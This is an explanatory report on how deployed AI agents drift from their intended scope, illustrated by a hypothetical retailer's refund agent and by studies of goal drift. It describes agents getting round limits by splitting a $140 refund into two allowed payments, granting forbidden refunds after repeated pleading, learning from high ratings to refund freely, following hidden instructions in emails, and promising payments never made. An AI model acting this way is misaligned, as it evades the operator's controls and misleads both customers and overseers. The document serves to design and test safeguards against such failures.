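# Keeping AI agents within their intended scope as customers, company rules and models change

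## How an agent comes to work outside the purpose it was built for

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Its operator is the organisation that deploys it and answers for what it does, as distinct from the company that made the model. An agent's design scope is the purpose, tasks, rules, tools and conditions for which the operator built and tested it. After launch, the agent's surroundings keep changing, and it may end up pursuing something other than its assigned goal or doing work that nobody has shown it can do.

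An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of how agentic systems fail, that a reader can usually check and correct a false statement, but an agent with access to a financial account can turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and can repeat it before anyone notices. This is partly because people check far less often than the system acts, which is part of how they define an agentic system.

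A hypothetical online retailer has a support agent that handles 10,000 conversations a week and may refund up to $100 within 30 days of purchase. Everything else goes to a member of staff in a handover, which includes the information that person needs to finish the case. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, describes an agent's authority by the tools it may read from, the tools it may write to and the gates it cannot bypass. The retailer's agent reads the order database and the help articles, and it writes refunds and emails. The payment system is a gate because it rejects any single refund above $100. At launch, no gate enforces the 30-day limit, which exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions that the model normally follows.

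### Goal drift and competence drift

Goal drift is an agent's movement from the goal or rules its operator gave it towards some other goal. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift in agents built on large language models (LLMs) as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task, which leads to actions that may look reasonable one at a time. At the retailer, calming an angry customer is a subgoal of settling the case under the shop's rules. If calming the customer takes over, the agent starts using refunds to end arguments. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) traces goal drift to biases that build up in what the agent stores. Susceptibility also varies with the setting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents that withstood direct pressure but often picked up the drift in a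 weaker agent's record.

Competence drift is a growing gap between the work an agent receives and the work its operator has shown it can do well. The agent may still be pursuing its assigned goal, but on cases that nobody tested. This can happen even when its instructions and model haven't changed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable procedures that agents use, describes how a change in a tool, a data format or a surrounding workflow can invalidate a procedure's assumptions even if nobody edits the procedure. A manager therefore can't rule out either kind of drift by checking that the agent's instructions are unchanged.

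Ordinary software testing gives little help here, because teams use it to establish correctness before release. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern, and counted 105 on behaviour and 14 on whether validity lasts. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, but they fit the complaint of the US standards agency NIST (2026) that methods and common terms for monitoring AI after deployment are still at an early stage.

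### Five sources of change

*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent as a core model plus tools, memory, learned skills and policies. Each part can change independently, and users' tasks also drift, even if the model stays frozen. The retailer therefore has five places to look for changes: memory, company rules, customer requests, tools and data, and the model.

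Memory is the least visible of these causes. Suppose the agent keeps short notes on past cases, each with the customer's rating. It refunds someone who had no good claim, and the customer gives five stars. A month later it is offering refunds to people who only asked where their parcel was. Each refund is under $100 and within 30 days, so no limit stops it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, produced nearly this result in a simulation with no attacker. They ran a service agent through 100 rounds of conversation and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

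The same researchers wrote 40 test cases with ready-made memories and gave them to seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 chose the action that had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the customer or the company. Without the memories, the models made no unsafe choices. This suggests that the memories caused the unsafe choices, but the researchers wrote the cases to contain a temptation, so the results don't show how often one would arise in a real shop.

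Stored notes can also distort smaller decisions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that remembered traits such as impatience or thrift changed the values agents passed to tools even when the trait was irrelevant. In a benchmark the researchers had refined as a stress test, the rate of degraded values across eight models was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. A long session can have a similar effect without stored notes, because the earlier turns remain in the text the model works from.

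Next, the retailer cuts the return window for electronics from 30 days to 14. Staff rewrite the agent's instructions but overlook an old help article that the agent can still search. When a customer asks to return headphones after 20 days, the agent finds the article and pays the refund. The article contains a stale rule, which is a rule that has been replaced but that the agent can still find or still follows. Returning headphones on day 20 is an affected task, one whose correct outcome the retailer meant to change. Returning a coat on day 20 or headphones on day 10 is a protected task, one whose outcome must stay the same. If the agent starts refusing coat returns on day 20, that is a regression, a task that worked before the change and fails after it.

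The same rule can be stored in several places. The agent's notes on earlier headphone refunds also record the 30-day window, and they remain after the article is deleted. Qian and colleagues constructed a comparable example to argue for a new kind of test. In it, a data service changes its settings. A light user gets an error and stops, while a heavy user's stored procedure carries the old assumption into reports and later compliance checks. Because the case is constructed, it illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how common it is.

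New kinds of customer requests can take an agent outside its purpose even if nobody at the company makes a mistake. The retailer begins to sell refurbished phones, and customers write that a screen has failed after five weeks. These are warranty claims, which a person should handle, but they read like late returns, so the agent refuses them under the return rule. If such messages make up 3% of the traffic, as many as 300 customers a week get an answer that is correct for late returns but doesn't address their warranty claims.

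Tools and data sources change in much the same way. Suppose the supplier of the order database changes the date field from the day of purchase to the day of delivery. The agent then counts the 30-day refund window from delivery and refunds goods bought 34 days ago. It receives a plausible date instead of an error message, and *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a finding by Kraishan that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

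Such changes are common. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the version histories of 515 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used connection standard. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Because many old versions no longer ran, the researchers had language models rewrite 123 servers to follow the patterns of change they had observed. On the rewritten tools, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since overtaken by stronger models, did 13.7% and 14.4% worse. Removing redundant tools did almost no harm, but adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, so an operator can't assume that a new tool is harmless.

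Last, the operator replaces the model. The retailer's old model handed over any request for a $130 refund. Under the same instructions, the new model pays two refunds of $65 instead, and the payment system accepts both. The retailer can detect the change only if it kept a baseline, which is a record of how the approved version behaved.

Problems are common after a company replaces the model in an AI system. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Of that group, 55% found the new model at least as good. The other 45% either saw performance drop and reworked the application, or went back to the old model. The survey did not ask which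 parts needed rework. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, explained that engineers fit their software to one model, and "a new model just maybe acts differently".

### Concept drift and what it leaves out

Machine learning has an older name for part of this. Concept drift, in the words of Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, refers primarily to a setting where "the relation between the input data and the target variable changes over time". Write X for the input and y for the correct output. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as a change in their joint probability from one time to the next:

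P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, y), where P(X, y) = P(X) · P(y | X)

The factorisation separates two kinds of change. If only P(X) changes, different inputs arrive but the correct answer to each stays the same, which is called virtual drift. Real drift is a change in P(y | X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Gama and colleagues illustrate real drift with someone who reads property news while looking for a home. After the reader buys one and starts planning a holiday, articles on dwellings stop being relevant and articles on holiday homes become relevant, though the stream of articles is the same.

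The retailer's refurbished phones change P(X). The new return rule changes P(y | X), so the probability that a refund is correct for $60 headphones returned on day 20 falls from 1 to 0. The redefined date field has a similar effect, since the same recorded date now calls for a different outcome.

However, the definition covers only the world outside the agent. Let π_t(a | x) be the probability that the agent takes action a on request x at time t. When the agent learns from stored notes to hand out refunds, or a new model splits a $130 refund in two, π changes but P may stay the same. Changes in π soon affect P too. If the agent refunds freely this month, some customers will learn to ask, and P(X) will be different next month.

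A single correct label per input also works poorly for support conversations. The agent might issue the right refund after opening another customer's order, so the evidence has to cover the whole sequence of steps, as Mirto and colleagues argue for agents generally. Methods for handling real drift also typically depend on learning later whether each prediction was right, but customers seldom report refunds they didn't deserve.

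The retailer chooses the day its return window shrinks, so it can prepare for the change. In this respect, the operator is better off than the theory supposes. Gama and colleagues write that change is generally assumed to be unexpected and unpredictable, though they allow that some changes are known in advance.

### Drift, launch error, attack or approved change

Among 10,000 conversations a week, some will have odd results. Gama and colleagues warn against confusing drift with an outlier, a one-off deviation that needs no adaptation. This mistake is easier to make with agents, because randomness in the model's output can lead the same agent to act differently from the same starting point. One strange refund is therefore weak evidence of drift. A repeated pattern needs an explanation, but it may have a cause other than drift.

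The fault may have been there since launch. For example, the agent may always have refunded gift cards against the shop's rules, and nobody checked until now. To find out, the retailer can replay such cases several times on the approved version, with its original rules and data and an empty memory. If that version also refunds the gift cards, the fault did not come from drift.

An attack can look the same from outside as a problem no attacker caused. Language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read, as Syed and colleagues explain, so a model may follow an instruction to pay that is hidden in a customer's email. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists planted memories, biased user feedback and noisy tool results as routes to the same gradual corruption in agents with memory, and only the planted memories require an attacker. The retailer cannot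 tell from the resulting refunds which route produced them, so it has to trace where the note or instruction came from.

An approved change produces the opposite mistake. After the electronics rule takes effect, refusals rise sharply, and a monitor that compares them with last month's figures raises an alarm even though the agent is doing what the retailer decided. Whether the law requires a new assessment of such a change is a separate question.

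The remedy depends on the cause. Rollback, the return to an earlier approved version, helps if the new model is at fault, but not if a date field has been redefined. The other main responses are re-validation, which is gathering new evidence that the agent is fit for its scope, and re-scoping, which is deliberately widening, narrowing, splitting or ending what it may do.

| Cause at the retailer | What repairs it | What leaves the fault in place |
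|---|---|---|
| Notes that link refunds to high ratings | Correct the notes and change how ratings feed into them | Restoring the earlier model with the same notes |
| Old article on electronics returns | Remove every copy of the 30-day rule; test both sides of day 14 | Repeating the launch tests, which assume 30 days |
| Warranty claims on refurbished phones | Hand them over, or test the agent on them and re-scope | Rollback to a version that never handled them either |
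| Redefined date field | Restore the purchase date and recheck refund decisions | Replacing the model |
| New model that splits refunds | Rollback, or rework the application and re-validate | Relying on the new model's higher benchmark scores |
| Gift-card error since launch | Correct the behaviour and add the case to the tests | Rollback to the launch version |
| Hidden instruction in an email | Block the route and search other conversations for it | Re-running ordinary test cases, which contain no attack |
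| Approved 14-day rule | Record the new behaviour as the baseline | "Correcting" the agent back to 30 days, which creates a fault |

None of these repairs undoes what the agent has already done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that resetting a model's memory does not return money the agent has sent or restore messages it has deleted. Refunds paid under the old article stay paid, and customers with broken phones are still waiting for a repair. The retailer has to find those cases and settle them one by one.

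## Recording and enforcing the agent's scope

An operator can judge whether a change has taken an agent outside its scope only if somebody wrote the scope down beforehand. The retailer's one-line scope, with its limits of $100 and 30 days, is too vague. It doesn't specify whether the $100 limit applies to a single payment or a whole order, so the retailer could not tell whether two refunds of $65 broke the rule. It also doesn't specify whether the agent should decline a return on day 34 or hand it over.

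Bilal and colleagues propose a fuller record called an operational assurance contract. For each level of autonomy, it sets out the permitted tools, required evidence, gates, budgets, rollout and rollback duties, and audit requirements. They present it as their own synthesis, not as evidence. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework by IBM staff, starts with a list of everything an agent can do with its tools, then records each capability's risks and an example of how it could go wrong. At the retailer, the entry for refunds would include the example of an agent splitting a large refund into smaller ones.

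### A record for the retailer's agent

The retailer could record the launch scope as follows. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Field | Entry at launch, 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle questions about orders, deliveries and returns under the shop's rules. High customer ratings are not a goal. |
| Permitted tasks | Answer order and delivery questions; refund returns that meet the rules below; decline returns after day 30 and offer the customer a person |
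| Excluded tasks | Warranty claims, exchanges, gift cards, address changes, and anything not on the permitted list |
| Amount rule | At most $100 in refunds per order. Owner: head of finance. In force from 1 March 2026. Enforcement: payment system for single refunds, otherwise instructions only. |
| Time rule | Refunds only within 30 days of the purchase date in the order database. Owner: head of returns. In force from 1 March 2026. Enforcement: instructions only. |
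| Tools and spending limits | Read: order database, help articles. Write: refunds, emails. Refunds stop for review at $90,000 a week. |
| Test evidence | Order questions: 392 of 400 correct. Returns within the rules: 300 of 300 correct. Late returns: 148 of 150 correct. Excluded tasks: 194 of 200 handed over. Gift cards: no tests. |
| Handover | When a task is excluded, a refund would break the amount rule, a tool fails, or the customer asks for a person. Include the order number, the request, any refund already paid and the reason. |
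| Versions | Model version, instructions 1.0, tool definitions 1.0, database format 7, help articles of 27 February, empty memory |
| Events that force a review | A new model; a change to a rule, tool or data field; a new product line; unlisted requests above 2% of weekly traffic; any refund outside the rules |

The weekly ceiling is needed because the limit on each order does little to control the total. One $100 refund in each of 10,000 conversations a week would cost $1 million. If the retailer expects 1,500 refunds a week averaging $40, or $60,000 in total, a ceiling of $90,000 leaves room for a busy week and still stops an agent that issues far too many refunds.

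Test evidence should include the number of cases as well as the result. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would still pass 300 independent cases without a mistake about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The perfect score on returns is therefore compatible with about 15 wrong decisions among 1,500 refunds a week, even if the test cases resemble real ones. A later reviewer can see from the gift card entry that nobody has shown the agent handles gift cards correctly.

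Each rule has an owner so that staff know who can change it and who must hear about a proposed exception. The enforcement entries show which rules depend only on the model following them.

### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles already write down the conditions under which a vehicle may drive itself, which they call its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD typically covers weather, geography, time of day and road type, according to the standard definition in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

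*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives a more exact definition. The operational domain is the whole environment a vehicle might meet, described through a standard list of attributes. The operational design domain (ODD) is the subset the vehicle is designed to operate in safely, specified by a set of statements about those attributes. For example, a maker might require a motorway, daylight and a speed of at most 100 km/h. If any of these conditions is not met, the vehicle is outside its ODD.

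The definition is useful because a machine can act on it. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) describes how a vehicle can detect that the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. For the retailer's agent, the equivalent is to hand over the case before it has paid or promised anything.

Part of the retailer's scope fits this model well, because order value, days since purchase, product category and delivery country are database fields that software can compare with set limits. Exact wording still matters because specifications in natural language can be ambiguous, a risk noted in the 2024 formalisation. "Within 30 days" could mean 30 days from purchase or from delivery, so the retailer's record states that the period starts on the purchase date.

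The analogy fails when the boundary depends on what a customer means. Nobody can list every possible driving situation or customer message, but engineers can at least describe driving situations by agreed attributes, many of which sensors can measure. The retailer has no sensor that distinguishes a late return from a warranty claim, so it needs a language model to read the message. If the agent itself reads it, a single misunderstanding can cause it both to answer wrongly and to miss that the case was out of scope. A conversation can also start within the scope and leave it three messages later. And unlike the weather, which doesn't change in response to a vehicle's limits, customers may adjust their wording to get a refund.

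Researchers disagree about how far the ODD has spread. According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies its definition of the ODD to any AI-based system. But *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that nobody has extended the ODD beyond vehicle-specific attributes, and proposes new categories, including the people who use a system. Both could be right if the general definition has spread faster than the detailed lists of attributes needed to apply it.

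Even car makers struggle to write these statements. In *Setting AI in context* (2022), researchers interviewed staff at an automotive supplier and found that assumptions about operating conditions were undocumented, the industry had no standard definitions, and the developers who built the functions were not involved enough. The retailer could make the same mistake by leaving the record to its software team, because its returns staff are more likely to know that customers say they want to "send back" a broken phone.

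### Instructions, permissions and outside checks

A written scope restrains an agent only if the retailer enforces it. The retailer can do this through the prompt, the text that sets out the model's role and rules. It can also set permissions on the tools, which determine what the agent's account may do. Or it can use ordinary software outside the model to check each proposed action against a coded rule before carrying it out.

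| Place of enforcement | What it guarantees | What a change costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing in a single case; tests only estimate how often the model complies | Minutes to edit, then new tests, because wording can affect unrelated tasks | The model overlooks the rule or acts on a reading that gets round it |
| Permissions on tools | The agent's account cannot make a forbidden call | An administrator must change and test the account's settings | Several permitted calls add up to a forbidden result, or another tool provides a way round |
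| Fixed checks outside the model | Every action that goes through the check meets the coded rule | A developer must change, test and release software | Wrong data or an outdated rule produces the same error every time |

Suppose a customer asks on day 12 to return boots that cost $140. Under the record, the agent should hand the case over. If the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, it will probably do so. But it may instead refund the full $140, for example if the customer politely keeps asking, and nothing else will stop the payment.

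The payment system's $100 limit is a permission, so the system rejects a call for $140. The agent then receives an error and may issue two $70 refunds instead, which the limit allows. To prevent this, the retailer could have the software open a handover as soon as the payment system rejects a refund, instead of returning the error to the model.

A permission can also cover a batch of work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may access and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Issuing a new credential each month takes work, but it forces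 the director to reconsider the limits.

For the boots, a fixed check could add up the refunds on each order. Let r be the requested refund, R the amount already refunded on the order and d the number of days since purchase. The check allows a refund only if:

r + R ≤ 100 and d ≤ 30

A single request for $140 fails. If the agent tries $70 twice, the first request passes because the total is below $100, but the second fails because it would bring the total to $140. This keeps the total within the limit but leaves the customer with half a refund and a staff member with a confusing case. With a better tool, the agent would name the item instead of choosing the amount. The software would then look up the price, find that $140 exceeds the limit and open a handover before paying anything.

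The check works only if its data and rules are correct. If someone redefines a date field, the software will consistently approve late refunds. After the electronics rule changes, it will apply the old window until a developer changes the code. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping such rules as versioned, logged software policies. The retailer could then find out which rule applied on the day of any disputed refund.

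Neither the payment limit nor the refund check covers the agent's emails. The agent could write "we have refunded your $140" without making a payment, and the retailer would have to honour the promise or disappoint the customer. The retailer can reduce this risk by sending refund confirmations from a template that takes the amount from the payment system. For harms that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as offensive content, IMDA accepts that a second model may be the most effective safeguard. That model can also make mistakes, so it doesn't offer the guarantee of a fixed limit.

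The retailer should therefore enforce limits on money and dates in software, and use instructions for matters that need judgement, such as tone or when to ask another question. Before launch, it should try to break each limit. To test the amount rule, it should request $101 in one refund and $140 split across two.

### Singapore's framework for agents

IMDA's recommendations cover the organisation around the agent as well as its software. The government launched the framework in January 2026 to guide companies that build or buy agents, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Version 1.5, released in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, added advice on choosing controls and managing changes.

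To limit the risk, IMDA asks companies to consider how likely an agent is to fail and how much harm a failure would cause. Companies should give the agent only the tools and data it needs, have it follow set procedures where possible, and prepare a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers fixed limits to instructions in a prompt, and recommends extra monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. By this standard, the retailer should either put the 30-day rule in software or have staff check a sample of refunds against it.

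The framework divides responsibility for agents among a company's leaders, product teams, security teams and users. Leaders set the permitted uses, and product teams test and monitor the agent. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. Nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

IMDA also asks companies to decide which actions need a person's approval, and gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need it. Elsewhere, though, it describes letting an agent make payments up to a set amount without approval. The retailer's $100 limit fits that description, but the retailer still has to justify the figure, because small losses can add up: 300 wrong refunds of $100 would cost $30,000.

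Gradual rollout limits the harm from faults that testing missed. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, a few trusted tools or lower-risk systems. A shop can't choose experienced customers, but it could send 5% of its conversations to the agent. That would be 500 conversations a week, including about 75 refunds if the usual proportion holds. Observing 300 refunds would take four weeks, so a one-week trial without complaints would be weak evidence for a full launch.

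The framework also recommends defining in advance which events start a review, including model updates, business changes and unusual behaviour. It suggests that minor changes such as "prompt refinements" may need only a light review. That is risky for an agent whose rules exist only in its prompt, because changing "30 days" to "60 days" is a small edit with a large effect. The retailer should classify an edit by the tasks it could affect rather than by the number of words it changes.

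In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a business software company, replaced its internal system for IT requests with an agent and divided the agent's scope by risk. Dayos first scored each type of request on how much harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse the action and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

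Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs, but the case study gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that a company can run such a division than that the division prevents harm. The method would still help the retailer, because two requests with the same dollar value can carry different risks. Staff can correct a wrong answer about a delivery date, but may never recover the money from a wrong refund.

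Singapore has since launched a toolkit for testing these boundaries. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reported in October that it tests whether agents respect their permissions and whether safeguards work. The framework may change again, since the government was reviewing its rules for more autonomous agents that month, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

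### Narrow and broad scopes

A narrow scope is easier to test, partly because there are fewer combinations of tasks to check. For example, a customer may ask about a late parcel and then decide to return it. Three permitted tasks can form three different pairs, while ten can form 45. Each new task also needs its own test cases, rules and handover conditions.

A narrow scope creates work for staff and delays customers. If the retailer's agent hands over 3,000 conversations a week and each takes six minutes, staff spend 300 hours a week on them, more than seven full-time jobs. The model may be able to handle some of those cases easily. A customer with a simple exchange may wait a day for a person only because nobody has tested the agent on exchanges.

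IMDA recommends splitting the work among several narrow agents rather than giving a single agent unrestricted access, because each agent can then have its own tools and permissions. But it also warns that agents with different goals can conflict, for instance when one offers refunds to settle complaints and another blocks them to protect revenue. The retailer would then have to test the agents together as well as separately.

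A better compromise is to let the agent read and draft widely while tightly limiting what it can do alone. Bilal and colleagues separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to carry it out. In their review of network and IT operations, they found relatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that make changes. Customer support is a different field, but the same caution is reasonable wherever an agent can spend money.

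For the $140 boots, the agent could check the order, confirm the purchase date and prepare the refund for an employee to approve. This uses more of the model's ability than simply handing over the case, and it leaves the spending limit unchanged. If the refunds it prepares prove reliable, the retailer will have evidence to support widening the agent's scope later.

This arrangement depends on staff checking the proposals. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. These figures are hard to interpret alone, since a 1% rejection rate could mean that the proposals are excellent or that the reviewers are careless. The retailer can tell which by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows to be wrong, with the payment disabled, and counting how many reviewers catch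 it.

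## Keeping a running agent to its goal and rules

An agent can stop following its instructions even if nobody has changed them. Suppose the retailer's agent is told to refuse refunds after 30 days, and a customer asks it to refund a coat on day 34. The agent correctly declines. The customer explains that the coat was for a sick relative, sends photographs, asks about another order and then returns to the refund. On the twentieth message, the agent pays. The 30-day rule was still in the agent's context, which is all the text a model reads before its next step, including its instructions, the earlier messages and the results from its tools. But as the context grows, the instructions become a smaller part of it.

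### Competing goals and past behaviour

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent to pursue a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. They then showed it news stories and emails that favoured profit, but never told it to change its goal. Each stock suited only one of the two goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

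To score drift, the researchers first ran the agent without any pressure, which gave them a neutral baseline. Let φ_b be the share of its available money that the agent put into suitable stocks in the baseline run, and φ_e the share under pressure. The score is:

drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

If the agent invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. Subtracting one from the other separates drift from incompetence, because an agent that picks the wrong stocks even without pressure has not drifted. The retailer could score its own agent this way. If the agent declines 98% of day-34 refunds when customers ask once and 78% when they keep pleading, its drift score is also 0.2.

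All four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. Their final scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the researchers added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other. Emails that bluntly demanded a change were less effective than those that appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by describing the needs of pension funds. The latter were the most effective, and a retailer's customers make similar appeals every day.

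In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. The longer it spent on the temporary goal, the more it tended to drift. Agents were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, but in the hardest version it kept so many old stocks that its score for inaction reached 0.72. An operator that reviews only its agent's actions would miss this kind of drift, which at the retailer might be a handover that the agent never makes.

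Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause by altering the agents' history. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single token (a word or part of a word) repeated to the same length, most drift scores fell substantially, so the distance between the instructions and the decision explained little of the drift. When they replaced the agents' past replies with meaningless strings, the agents became more likely to produce such strings as the number of examples grew. When they emptied the history but kept the fund's holdings and the instructions, drift no longer rose with the length of the temporary phase.

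These results suggest that an agent tends to continue any pattern of behaviour in its context. The researchers call the evidence from the meaningless strings only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. If agents do behave this way, each exception the retailer's agent grants makes it more likely to grant another in the same conversation.

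### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the investment test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift, while the older GPT-4o mini still drifted. That is a clear improvement, but on an easy test. In *Technical Report*, an earlier version of their study, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had already advised against using the test to compare future models, because it was too simple to measure drift reliably even in the best model of the time.

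The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Each model received the record of a drifting GPT-4o mini run and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on drifting. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably recovered, and in the longest goal-switching test only GPT-5.1 did.

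The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorted a queue of patients, most of the same models recovered from the weaker agent's record. *Inherited Goal Drift* suggests that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a fund, though this test used only five runs per condition.

A retailer could create the same problem if, to save money, it had a cheap model answer the first ten messages and a stronger one take over when the case became difficult. The stronger model would then read ten messages in which the cheap model's replies had become steadily more generous. It might do better with only the facts of the case.

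In another test, the experimenters let each agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to demand lower emissions while keeping the conversation history. Standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently stayed with the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A model that follows an instruction in a new conversation may therefore disregard it when an operator introduces it partway through an existing one.

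Choosing a model that ranks the operator's instructions above the user's does not sufficiently protect against drift either. Qwen3-235B usually followed the operator's instructions when a user message directly contradicted them, but it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet they switched goals reliably when the instructions changed. The retailer has to test for drift itself, using long conversations.

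### Rules that conflict with a model's values

Models also acquire preferences in training, such as a tendency to protect private data, and some rules conflict with those preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a fixed rule. One rule favoured speed over security by telling the agent to reuse a stored login instead of checking it again, while the code contained comments in favour of the safer method. Other rules set convenience against security, or the usefulness of data against privacy. The researchers also tested rules that favoured the opposite value in each pair.

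GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule without pressure, but under pressure it often broke rules that favoured convenience over security or usefulness over privacy. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, broke a privacy rule in response to comments about the usefulness of data.

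An agent may therefore break the operator's rule by drifting towards behaviour most people would approve of. Ten runs per condition are too few to estimate rates precisely, and every pair involved security or privacy, so the experiment doesn't show that a rule about refunds would erode in the same way. But refusing a late return from a bereaved customer plausibly conflicts with a trained tendency to help, and the appeals to helpfulness in the investment test suggest a similar conflict. The retailer should test its strictest rules on cases where the customer has a very sympathetic reason for wanting an exception.

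### Prohibitions and positive duties

Models may also follow some rules for longer than others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, compared duties with prohibitions in 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each model helped to debug a web application and, in the second turn, read a policy file containing three duties and five prohibitions. One duty was to include an incident number in every response, and one prohibition was on using bullet points. All eight rules concerned formatting, so software could check them exactly. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the model had to write a long report, which Gamage checked against every rule.

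Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time, so a monitor that checked only for the number would have missed every violation of the ban.

The proposed cause is attention, the process by which a model gives more weight to some parts of its context than to others. As the conversation grows, the added text can draw weight away from the policy file. A duty is easier to keep following than a ban because every earlier response contains the incident number, which gives the model many examples to continue. A response that obeys a ban on bullet points contains no sign of the ban.

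Gamage calls this a hypothesis because commercial models don't expose their attention weights. Another test, on two models, compared descriptions of 20 cloud tools with neutral descriptions at least as long. The content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62% of the added failures in one model and all of them in the other. Length alone also explained little in the investment experiment.

The headline result is broader than the data behind it. Gamage recorded results rule by rule for only four models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, broke the bullet-point ban in just 2 of 363 trials. Even in Mistral, compliance varied widely between bans. Without the extra tools, compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53% by turn 25, but compliance with bans on the first person and the word "however" was still at least 97%. Qwen 3.5 also often failed to carry out a duty, which was to end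 each response with a fixed marker. The data better support a narrower claim, that models are prone to break bans on things they tend to do anyway.

For the retailer, such a ban might be "never tell a customer that a refund is on its way before the payment system confirms it". Support agents naturally reassure customers, so this rule deserves more testing than a duty to quote the order number. Gamage's models also read the policy in a file they opened during the conversation, so the result is more relevant to a rule in the retailer's help articles than to one in the agent's standing instructions.

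### Rules that disappear from a summary

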